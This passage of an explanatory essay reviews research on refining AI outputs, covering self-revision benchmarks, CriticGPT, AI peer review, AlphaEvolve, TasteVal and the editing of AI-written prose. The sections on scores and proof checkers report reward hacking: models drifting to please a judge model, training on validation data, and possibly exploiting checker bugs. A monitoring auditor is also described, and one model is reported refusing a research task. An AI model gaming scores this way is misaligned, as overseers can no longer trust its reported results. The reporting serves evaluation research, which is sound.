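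The checklist alone accounts for most of the improvement. Gemini mostly lacked a list of requirements, and when given one, it was fairly good at checking its answer against the list and filling the gaps. Telling it exactly where it had failed fixed another 189 answers, while 53 still failed.

Some of this improvement may come from hints rather than fault-finding, because a checklist based on a reference answer can give away part of the answer. For example, if the checklist included "the essay concludes that the contract is void", the model would no longer need to work out that conclusion.

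A model can also write its own checklist, but the results are much worse. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested such a method on puzzles, chess problems and competition mathematics. Average accuracy fell for all four of the OpenAI and DeepSeek models tested, and for OpenAI's o3-mini it fell from 73% to 49%. Most of that drop came from a single arithmetic puzzle, on which o3-mini went from 87% to zero, so something other than bad reasoning may have gone wrong. The tasks also differ from those in RefineBench. Still, a checklist seems to help mainly when whoever writes it knows more about the right answer than the model does.

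Lee and colleagues also gave models only half of the checklist items as feedback. The models fixed the faults the feedback covered but struggled with the rest. A reviewer who points out only some of an essay's problems therefore can't expect the model to work out the others.

The guided scores are an upper bound on what a reviewer could add by pointing out faults, because the guidance came from an answer key and the same model judge that supplied it also marked the revised answers. A real reviewer has no key, will overlook some faults and will complain about some things that are fine. Lee and colleagues didn't test how quickly the benefit shrinks as the feedback gets worse.

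### Rounds that spoil more than they repair

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, so it works through a problem in writing before it answers. Its pass rate barely changed over four self-revisions, but the underlying figures changed a lot.

| | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 42.7% | 25.0% |
| Wrong before, right after | 1.4% | 8.1% |
| Right before, wrong after | 2.6% | 19.1% |
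| Wrong before and after | 53.3% | 47.8% |

These figures almost certainly count individual checklist items, since only about 8% of R1's full answers passed. Lee and colleagues, however, describe the figures as shares of responses.

On that reading, the first revision repaired 2.6% of the wrong items (*g*) and spoiled 5.7% of the right ones (*b*). The second repaired about 14% and spoiled 43%. Despite its higher repair rate, the second revision did far more damage overall, lowering the share of right items from 44.1% to 33.1%. The earlier formula for where accuracy settles does not apply here, because both rates changed too much between rounds.

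The pass rate stayed at about 8.5% during that second revision, so most of the damage must have been to answers that were already failing at least one item, and anyone who looked only at the pass rate would have missed it.

R1 wrote 69.7% less reasoning after its first answer. In an example from a later round, it checked that its existing solution was consistent and decided it needed no real changes, without trying another approach. That may explain why it repaired so little, but not why the second revision spoiled so much.

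Law was the main exception to the poor results. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points on the law problems when revising on its own, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. On roughly 140 problems, those gains are about 11 and 7 extra passes. GPT-5, by contrast, refined poorly in law but well in mathematics and statistics.

The law essays may have improved because a bar exam essay has to cover many separate issues. On a second look, a model can add an issue it forgot without disturbing the rest, whereas a new step in a mathematical argument may undermine everything after it. Madaan and colleagues gave a similar reason for their gains on the sentences with 30 concepts, where a model has many chances to leave something out on its first attempt. GPT-5's results don't fit this explanation, though, so it is only a guess.

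### When further rounds stop helping

Even with perfect guidance, most of the benefit comes early. Gemini's pass rate rose by 46.9 points in its first guided revision, then by 11.5, 4.4 and 2.4 points in the next three. Madaan and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2023, with smaller gains. When their models tried to make programs run faster, the average score rose by 5 points in the first round and by 0.9 in each of the next two.

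Letting a model work for longer didn't solve the problem either. In RefineBench, most models stopped on their own around the third or fourth version, well before their answers were good enough, but the models that kept revising longer tended to have lower pass rates. Gemini did better overall when it was allowed to reason more, but it gained little from one revision to the next.

Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, had four models write 12 successive versions of each answer. The instructions were either vague, such as "Improve it", or specific, such as a request to make a program more readable. Vague instructions usually stopped helping after the first few versions. In one programming condition, 90% of Claude Sonnet 4's first programs passed their tests, but pass rates often fell almost to zero by the fourth version.

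That collapse is partly an artefact of the experiment. After the first version, the prompt contained only the model's latest output and the instruction to improve it. Without the original task, the model couldn't check whether a tidier program still did what the user had asked for. A refinement loop should keep the task and the earlier drafts in the prompt, as *Self-Refine* does.

Javaji and colleagues also found a case where late rounds helped a lot. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, averaged 6.9% on very hard mathematics problems at first and 40.5% by the twelfth version. When the instruction was to explain each step in more detail, it reached about 82%. That is surprisingly high for such a weak model, and all 12 versions were marked by a Gemini model that had been given the correct answer, so I would want a stricter marker to confirm the result before relying on it.

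More recent work agrees with the 2023 reasoning results, although it uses models from 2025 or earlier. Wan and colleagues found that one round of *Self-Refine* lowered average accuracy for three of four OpenAI and DeepSeek models, including a fall from 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1. Their own method, which asks the model to restate the problem's known quantities, constraints and type before trying again, raised the average for all four, from 30% to 54% in the best case. This is arguably closer to making a second attempt with better instructions than to correcting the first.

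Park (2025), in *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM*, recommends changing only the faulty parts of an answer, because complete rewrites often dropped things the earlier version had got right. This is a way to lower *b*.

The newest models may be better at finding their own faults, but their better first answers also leave less to repair.

### A person, a model, or both as the critic

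Outside a benchmark, someone or something has to check answers without an answer key. For some tasks a mechanical check can do this, as with the algorithms in the next section. The rest need a person, another model, or both.

OpenAI compared these options for computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a model called CriticGPT to write critiques of programs. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so that they would know what the faults were. Other contractors, who typically had five years' experience with the programming language, then reviewed the code and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

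CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human reviews in 63% of cases. But CriticGPT also reported more bugs that didn't exist and made more trivial complaints.

In the combined arrangement, each contractor started with a review that CriticGPT had already filled in. These teams of contractor and model were about as thorough as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms, though still more than people working without it. The contractors mostly kept or deleted the model's comments, and less often added their own. So they mainly filtered the criticism, which is a smaller job than finding the faults.

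The comparison has important limits. The programs were short, and CriticGPT had trained mainly on the same kind of inserted bug. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that some people could outperform the model. Their contractors wrote fewer comments than it did and sometimes didn't know the software library used in the code. The study also evaluated only the criticism, not whether it led to better code.

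OpenAI ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a first contractor had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, a second contractor who saw the criticism lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without any criticism, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The two groups aren't directly comparable, because the first contained only examples CriticGPT had picked out as suspicious. But finding those examples is most of what someone cleaning up training data needs.

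### AI reviews of research papers

By 2026 the models were much stronger, and researchers were comparing them with better reviewers. In October, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) used 124 draft papers from a Harvard service that pays outside experts to help authors before they submit to a journal. Of the authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their human review as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, and GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, compared its reviews with the human ones.

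*Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review to the human one in 132 of 134 pairs. In the other two, its choice depended on which review it saw first. A check against the manuscripts also found fewer errors in the AI reviews, in 57 of 1,039 assessments of claims (5.5%) compared with 152 of 956 for the human reviews (15.9%).

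Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, raises the objection that an AI judge may favour AI writing. King and Worthington had anticipated this and rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, notes that the AI reviews kept their lead. King and Worthington also asked three former journal editors to compare ten pairs each without knowing which review was which, and the editors chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements.

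But those editors hadn't read the papers. They could see which review was more thorough and better organised, but not whether it had found the most important weakness. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that they may not have been experts in the relevant fields, and that an AI model had produced the criteria for the comparison. GPT-5.5 did get the full manuscripts in a later check and still preferred at least 132 of the 134 AI reviews, as Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports. That helps with the first complaint but leaves an AI as the judge. (Model judges do worse still on literary prose, as a later section shows.)

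Results are closer when experts do the judging. In an evaluation by CMU (Carnegie Mellon University), scientists assessed each comment, and GPT-5.2's reviews matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer's on 48.6% of papers. That is impressive against the best reviewer of each paper, but far below 132 out of 134. The two comparisons also used different models and papers, so the choice of judges may not explain the whole gap.

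Li's other objection matters more for refinement. In a normal journal review, authors have to answer every comment, and Li describes an AI-generated review with more than 30. Li found no study that had tested AI reviews under that requirement. King and Worthington didn't measure whether papers improved after either kind of review. An AI review could do better in every comparison and still lead to a worse paper if the authors spend their time on 25 small points and neglect the important one.

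The largest trial in real use suggests that this worry is reasonable. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how AAAI-26, a major AI conference, added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses and rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the AI reviews scored 0.67 points better for identifying technical errors. They scored 0.38 points worse for overemphasising minor issues and 0.22 points worse for making technical errors of their own.

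These ratings weren't blind, and people chose whether to respond. Authors supplied about 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors rate criticism of their own work more harshly, the overall averages would be biased in favor of the AI reviews.

The committee members' answers suggest that people and models notice different things. About 47% agreed that the AI had raised concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

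Each AI review cost less than a dollar, so it makes sense to get the model's criticism first and then have a person delete the false and trivial comments, as the CriticGPT contractors did. The person also needs to look for what the model missed, which people did less often in OpenAI's study. A reviewer could write a few comments before seeing the model's list, though none of these studies tested whether that helps.

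## Algorithms and research experiments: refinement guided by an automatic score

The case for leaving people out of the refinement rounds is strongest when a computer can score the output. Reviewers can disagree about whether a paper has improved, but it is much easier to settle whether one program runs faster than another, because a computer can run both, check their answers and time them, and can repeat this thousands of times. In the examples below, people still do a lot of work, mostly before the loop starts or after it stops.

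### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves computer programs by trial and error. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person first supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator (a program that scores proposed solutions). One of AlphaEvolve's test problems asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. An evaluator for this problem could count the spheres in an arrangement and give a score of zero if any two overlapped.

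The rest runs without a person:

1. The software selects some of the better programs so far and puts them in a prompt.
2. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the code. A fast model supplies many ideas and a stronger one supplies fewer, better ones.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
4. The software stores the best correct programs, and the cycle repeats.

The store keeps some variety, such as programs of different lengths, so that the search doesn't spend all its time polishing one idea.

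As in the loop Hammar and colleagues describe, a bad proposal does no lasting harm if the score is right, because the earlier program stays in the store. The loop can therefore make progress even when nearly all of the models' proposals are bad. If each proposal independently has a 1% chance of being an improvement, 500 proposals have a 99.3% chance of including at least one. A person who spent five minutes on each would need about 42 hours to review all 500.

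### What the loop achieved

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) and a follow-up a year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), report these results among others:

| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| Scheduling work in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources on average |
| A core calculation in training Gemini | 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
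| Finding workable settings for a power grid with a neural network | Success rate rose from 14% to over 88% |
| More than 50 open mathematics problems | Matched the best known solution in about 75% and beat it in about 20% |

In the sphere problem, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, a record at the time. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square tables) of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, after 15 successive changes to the program that searched for the method. The ordinary method takes 64. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 7 for a pair of 2×2 matrices, so applying it at two levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 for a 4×4 pair.

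These are successes that the company chose to publish. The mathematics problems are more informative than the rest because Google DeepMind reports how many it tried. But other groups have had similar success with the same approach. An open-source system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. In Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026), Claude worked largely on its own, using an automatic evaluator, and improved on the best published designs for eight quantum circuits, some by a factor of ten or more.

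### What people still did

Google DeepMind set up most of the mathematics experiments within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering constraints they hadn't written down and finding scores that led to valid solutions.

Both accounts may be right. A sphere problem has an exact definition of success, while a practical problem often has requirements that nobody thinks to mention until a program violates them. The expert then changes the evaluator and starts a new run, so a loop that needs no one during a run can still need someone between runs.

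People can also learn from the results. Google DeepMind quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that quick tests of possible inequalities improve mathematicians' intuition and help them find rigorous proofs. A record of scored programs might also be good training data for a model, but neither announcement includes a test of this.

### Choosing the next experiment

AlphaEvolve can try many bad ideas because each try takes little compute. In research on AI models, a single experiment can occupy an expensive processor for hours, so it helps to choose experiments carefully.

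*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how well people and models make that choice. A "Researcher", either a model or a human expert, describes an experiment in words. A coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The Researcher then interprets the result and proposes the next experiment. This continues until the run has used 40 hours on a single H100 (an Nvidia processor for AI work) or 120 hours have passed. Because every Researcher has the same coding agent, programming skill shouldn't affect the comparison much.

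The eight tasks cover topics such as selecting training data, training language models, predicting human preferences and making models resist malicious prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that future models can't learn the answers, but they published one unused task. In that task, the Researcher selects 500 million tokens (word fragments) from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. A small model then trains on the selection, and the score depends on how well it predicts text in each language. Chinese has 1.47 billion tokens and Zulu only 12 million, but both count equally toward the score, so the Researcher has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu text.

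The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each did 4 to 16 hours of paid reading on the topic before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments.

### What the 2.3-fold result means

Jaffe and Sherburn measure efficiency by the processor time needed to reach a given score. A model's "compute multiplier" is the expert's time divided by the model's time. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40.

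An average run with Opus 5.5 also cost far less than an expert, at $282 compared with $9,123. Most of the expert's cost is salary at $119 an hour, which implies about 70 hours of work per attempt.

The comparison favors the humans in one respect, because it sets the best expert attempt on each task against the model's average over several runs. A typical run by Opus 5.5 therefore did better than the best of the two or more experts who tried the task. With so few people per task, though, the best of them may be some way below the best in the field.

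The exact size of the lead is uncertain because results on individual tasks often differed by orders of magnitude, and Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight. The figure is also partly indirect. Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with the earlier Claude Opus 5.0 and then convert the result into expert units, because a direct comparison can't measure how far a model goes beyond the expert's best score.

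The figure of 2.3 also does not mean that the final results were 2.3 times as good. Across models, efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of the final result has doubled only about every 14.6 months.

TasteVal had no mixed teams of experts and models, which is its biggest gap for anyone designing a human-in-the-loop process. Neither group had advice from the other. An expert who briefly checked Opus 5.5's plan every ten hours might have improved the plan a lot or slowed the work down.

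Some evidence suggests where such an expert could help. In the strongest human runs, people first measured how much the score varied when nothing important had changed, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Humans had less of an advantage in originality than one might expect. Jaffe and Sherburn found no official submission, by a model or a person, with a genuinely new component.

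### Taking the score away

On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation scores, so the models had to devise their own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison with the experts is also unfair to the models, because the experts had access to their scores. Still, both multipliers fell by more than half, which suggests that a good part of the models' success depended on a person having defined success for them.

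Models look weaker when they have to judge which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for human researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and with 92 pairs the margin of error on Fable 5's score is about ten points either way. The score measures agreement with human preferences, though, and the researchers could be wrong about which proposal would work out better.

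### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematical proofs have an unusually good automatic check. If someone writes a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer can verify every step. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open for more than 160 years.

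Alpöge found the proof with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement at length. In it, Alpöge says he chose to combine two ideas from a simpler setting, then guided the work to the matching situation in the real problem. From there, Claude "far outpaced" him. For example, Claude suggested repeating a construction called a theta lift √X times for a sum over the numbers up to X, so a sum up to a million would need about a thousand repetitions.

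The announcement's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November and starts with an argument that OpenAI had just published. Alpöge and Claude had been working together for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that *Quanta Magazine* contrasted this repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

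Anthropic describes an earlier request that led Claude to a new result about the zeros of the same function but not to a proof of the hypothesis. The resulting paper, Claude (2026), credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. Comparing the two attempts doesn't show how much Alpöge's guidance mattered, because the earlier one also had a person guiding it and came before the October advances.

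The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four requirements: the formal statement must express the real hypothesis, the code must compile, it must prove that exact statement, and the proof must be valid. Checking the proof took about a day, and software handled almost all of these requirements. But experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the formal statement, because a checker can't determine whether a correctly proved theorem is the one people cared about.

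In October, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results produced by its model. The average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports 372 results from about 4,000 attempted problems, with complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. It notes that four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had also withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

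A verified proof may teach people very little at first. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page working guide to the argument, written with three AI systems. The guide still relies on 13 statements that it doesn't prove, although the Lean code proves the theorem. Mathematicians were quicker to understand one of OpenAI's October results, a proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes number theorists making sense of it within two weeks. The proof combined ideas they already knew, which helped.

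### When the score rises and quality doesn't

The proof checker Lean rejects a proof that is only nearly right. Reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving the output, is easier with most other automatic scores.

Model judges are an obvious target for gaming. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He, Bowman and colleagues (2024) had one model edit essays while another rated them. The editing model was not told to fool the judge, but over repeated rounds the ratings drifted away from human judgement, so a higher score no longer meant a better essay.

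A noisy score can make a loop record improvements that aren't real, even if the score is accurate on average. Suppose a loop tries 100 changes that make no real difference, and the score has normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of one point. The best result of the 100 will, on average, be about 2.5 points too high, and the loop will keep that version as an improvement. With 1,000 useless changes, the best result will be about 3.2 points too high.

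Scoring the winner again on fresh data removes the advantage it got from luck. TasteVal does this by showing researchers only a validation score while they work and taking their final result from a separate test set. A developer could also make the loop measure random variation first, as the experts usually do.

TasteVal also measured outright rule-breaking in 2026. An auditor based on Opus 5.5 read the records of every run, and people confirmed whatever it flagged. The auditor found no violations in the official submissions of four leading models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Among the invalid submissions it found, the most common violation (33%) was training on the validation data.

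That is encouraging, but the loop was well defended. Jaffe and Sherburn spent about 30 hours building each task and tried to break it themselves. The Researcher couldn't run code or see the test data, and two other models monitored what passed between it and the coder. People didn't check the runs that the auditor passed, so they wouldn't have caught what it missed. Opus 5.5 made about 42 runs, so even if a perfect auditor found nothing, the true rate could still be up to 7%.

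When Opus 4.8 did both jobs without a monitor, 1 of its 48 scored submissions broke the rules, and it was slightly more likely to pursue validation-score gains that were only noise. It was about as efficient as before and cost roughly half as much, so a developer might reasonably accept the extra risk and audit the results afterwards.

Proof checkers can have bugs too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recounts the worry that a model might exploit one instead of finding a proof. Breitner hadn't seen a model do this without someone asking it to, but the number of bugs found in Lean and its checkers spiked in 2026. Breitner responded by writing a checker that comes with a proof of correctness. The Lean and Mathlib communities used it on the Riemann proof, along with several others.

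### When a score can replace a person in each round

A score can do the judging in every round if:

- it covers everything the output must not lose, so that a speed test, for example, comes with a test for correct answers;
- the model can't raise it by any route except improving the output, such as reading the test data or editing the scoring program;
- the improvements are larger than the noise, or the winner has to pass a fresh test;
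- a failed attempt is cheap and does no damage outside the loop;
- the task doesn't depend on facts that only a person can supply.

The first condition is the hardest to verify, because people often discover what they left out only when they see a high-scoring result they dislike. A short trial run helps by giving an expert a few top outputs to review. If the expert would happily use them, the score is probably good enough for a longer run. If the expert objects, the evaluator should be revised to account for the objection in every later round.

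Looking again at the end is worthwhile because a long search has more chances than a short one to find a weakness in the score. In the earlier example, reading the best five of the 500 programs would take 25 minutes, compared with 42 hours for all of them.

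## AI-written prose: professional editors, automatic editing, and edits as training data

The quality of fiction can't be measured automatically the way a program's running time can, so an automated loop for prose has to take its standard from people or from another model. In the most thorough attempt to take it from people, professional writers corrected AI-written paragraphs by hand. Their edits were used as examples for an automatic editor, and later as training data for a model that scores prose. The automatic editor improved the paragraphs but did not do as well as the writers. The scoring model is useful, though weaker than its main reported accuracy suggests.

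### What the writers changed

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, hired 18 writers with formal training in creative writing to edit 1,057 paragraphs written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, all now old models. About three-quarters of the paragraphs were literary fiction, and the rest were essays, travel writing and the like. The prompt told the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language, but this had little effect.

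The writers made 8,035 edits, or about eight per paragraph, and assigned each to one of seven categories. The resulting collection is called LAMP (Language model Authored, Manually Polished).

| Fault | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | 28% |
| Poor sentence structure | 20% |
| Unnecessary or redundant exposition | 18% |
| Cliché | 17% |
| Purple (needlessly ornate) prose, lack of specific detail, and inconsistent tense, together | about 17% |

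A model wrote "Janet lay in bed each night, her mind a whirlpool of restless thoughts". A writer marked this as a cliché and rewrote it so that Janet lay "prone in her bed and unable to sleep".

Other edits added facts that were not in the draft. One writer replaced a vague phrase about "unsaid words that floated between them" with a plain statement that the character needed time to think, then added, "She hadn't told them her boyfriend was black." Inventing a fact is acceptable in a novel but not in a job application.

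### How the automatic editor works

The automatic editor works in two steps. First, a model reads a paragraph and a few example paragraphs that writers have marked, then lists the faulty phrases and assigns each a category. Next, the model replaces each phrase using a separate prompt for its category, which includes 25 rewrites by professional writers. A program inserts the replacements and leaves the rest of the text unchanged, which should limit damage to sentences that were already fine.

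For the Janet example, the model produced "Janet lay in bed each night, unable to sleep", which is arguably neater than the writer's version. The model was generally good at fixing purple prose, because the fix is usually a simpler sentence. For example, it changed "Confusion clouded his understanding like the haze hanging over the park" to "he remained confused".

The model was bad at adding detail. One draft described a man who "seems to embody the city's frustrations and disappointments". When the model made this more specific, it used a cliché, giving him eyes that were "a deep well of anger and desperation".

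### The blind test

Twelve of the 18 writers came back to judge 200 sets of three paragraphs: the unedited draft, a version edited by a writer, and a version edited by a model. The versions were unlabeled and in random order, and nobody judged a paragraph they had worked on. Three writers ranked each set from 1 (best) to 3, which gave 600 rankings.

In half of the sets, the model picked out the phrases and rewrote them. In the other half, a professional writer picked out the phrases and the model rewrote them.

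| Version | Average rank when the model found the faults | Average rank when a writer found them |
|---|---|---|
| Edited by a writer | 1.47 | 1.53 |
| Edited by a model | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| Unedited | 2.55 | 2.47 |

Judges put the writer's version first in 65% of rankings and the unedited draft last in about 60%. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.505 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

Having a writer help find the faults made almost no difference, so Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that rewriting is the bottleneck. The automatic editor had the seven categories and marked examples to help it find faults, much as Gemini did when Lee and colleagues gave it the checklist. This may explain the apparent conflict with RefineBench, where models could fix most faults but rarely found them. The editor's choice of phrases overlapped with the writers' choices almost as much as the writers'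 choices overlapped with one another's (0.46 against 0.57, where 1 is complete overlap).

The fixes also differ in difficulty, because an exam checklist can contain part of the right answer, while the label "cliché" doesn't indicate what to write instead. And since the two columns come from different paragraphs, the comparison could have missed a small benefit from the writer's help.

### Why an edit carries more than a choice

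Two separate drafts of a paragraph differ in nearly every sentence, so a preference label doesn't show why someone chose one over the other, and both may be bad. An edited paragraph differs from its original in perhaps eight places, so whatever made it better must be in those places. The editor has also named each fault and supplied a replacement.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, identify three kinds of training data in a single edit:

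- a demonstration, since the edited text is something to imitate;
- a preference for the edited version over the original;
- a cost, since a draft that needed more changes was probably worse.

A user's edit can give conflicting training signals. If a busy user fixes only the worst sentence, the result is a poor example to imitate but still better than the original. In experiments with simulated users, combining methods that use the different signals worked better than relying on one.

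LAMP's writers earned $100 for each batch of 25 paragraphs, which typically took three hours. That is about seven minutes and $4 per paragraph, or roughly 127 hours and $4,200 for the whole collection. Having someone quickly pick the better of two drafts would cost much less, but careful choices by experts aren't cheap either. In the follow-up study below, professional writers earned $10 for each set of three versions they ranked.

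Edits also reflect the editor's taste. When three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, one averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others about six. The researchers didn't measure whether the writers learned from editing, and some writers felt robotic making repetitive corrections.

### A judge trained on 1,000 edited paragraphs

In April 2025 the same researchers used the edits to train reward models for writing quality (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*). They used an enlarged LAMP of 1,282 pairs: 1,000 for training, 67 for adjusting the settings and 215 for testing.

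The model learns from each pair that the edited version is better. The writers also scored every paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing, which shows how much it improved. A simple preference label doesn't distinguish a paragraph that rises from 3 to 8 from one that rises from 6 to 7. The researchers had to adjust for harsh and generous scorers, because one writer's typical starting score was 7 and another's was 2. Showing each pair in both orders gave 2,000 comparisons, and the scores gave another 2,000 examples.

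The best reward model was a small one that processes text but doesn't generate it. It matched human judgements 74.3% of the time on a benchmark of 4,729 comparisons from five sources, where guessing would score 50%. Most general-purpose models scored only slightly above chance, or below it.

That 74.3% is an average of five scores, and one source inflates it. Each pair in that source has one human text and one AI text, so a judge can do well just by recognising AI text. A commercial AI detector scored 100% on it. The last column below averages the other four scores.

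| Judge | All five sources | Without the human-against-AI source |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on edits | 74.3% | 67.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 64.3% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o, given five examples | 54.3% | 58.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 51.7% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4o | 40.9% | 49.3% |

The reward model's lead over o3 shrinks from ten points to about four. Most of the remaining lead comes from LAMP's own test pairs, where the reward model scored 72.6% and o3 scored 41.4%. On choices made by the general public, the reward model scored 51%. It has apparently learned the preferences of trained writers, which may differ from those of most readers.

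### Models prefer AI-written prose

GPT-4o matched the human judgement on only 7.5% of the human-against-AI pairs, so it nearly always chose the AI text. Xu and colleagues found the same bias with CVs, and it makes an unaided model a poor way to judge whether a human edit has helped.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 amateur stories from Reddit with 100 by models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Human readers, who didn't know which were which, gave the two groups similar marks for creativity, 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. A model judge gave every AI story a perfect 5 for creativity, originality and fluency. The study used only one judge model and no professional stories.

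The bias also appears outside fiction. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human drafts of literature reviews first. An uncalibrated model judge rated the same drafts at 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's at 2490, on the scale used for chess ratings. A gap that size implies the judge would almost never choose the human draft over GPT-5.2's.

Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, found that people and models both rate literary text lower when a label attributes it to AI, and that models do so more strongly. A fair comparison therefore has to hide the source, as the LAMP test did.

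### Letting the reward model choose

A reward model can also select edits. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on the LAMP edits, then had them produce 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts. The reward model scored every version and discarded any that scored below its original draft.

Nine professional writers ranked the draft, the top-scoring edit and a randomly chosen surviving edit. The top-scoring edit had an average rank of 1.58, the random edit 2.09 and the draft 2.26. The random edit was only slightly better than no edit, so most of the gain came from having many versions and a decent way to choose among them. AlphaEvolve also benefits from choosing among many versions, and its score is far more reliable.

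The writers agreed with the reward model's preference 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the scores differed by more than one point. For gaps of half a point or less, an individual writer agreed only 55% of the time, while for gaps above three points the figure was 80%. That is useful for routing. A publisher could trust the large gaps and have an editor look at the close calls. (The next section deals with choosing which items people should label.)

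The test included no version edited by a person, so it can't show how close the best automatic edit came to professional work.

### When users' edits contain facts the model never had

People who use AI writing tools at work routinely correct drafts, and their edits provide data without anyone having to pay them extra. But they often have information that the model lacks.

In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied notes that an AI product had drafted from conversations between clinicians and patients. They estimate that over 45% of the notes clinicians edited contain at least one addition that the model's input didn't support. For example, a doctor might add a test result that arrived after the visit. The edit is correct, but a model that learns to imitate it learns to write down test results it hasn't seen.

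Real edited notes are private, so their experiment used edits that GPT-5.5 had simulated from doctors' real summaries. Training on the raw edits made the drafts more like doctors' own summaries but also added more unsupported content. They then split each revision into single edits and undid those that relied on outside information or reflected one clinician's personal style. Training on the remaining edits kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the unsupported content. Training on Zhu and colleagues' interview answers would also lead to unsupported content, because the candidate's help consists almost entirely of facts the model lacked.

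### Whether the gap with professional writers has closed

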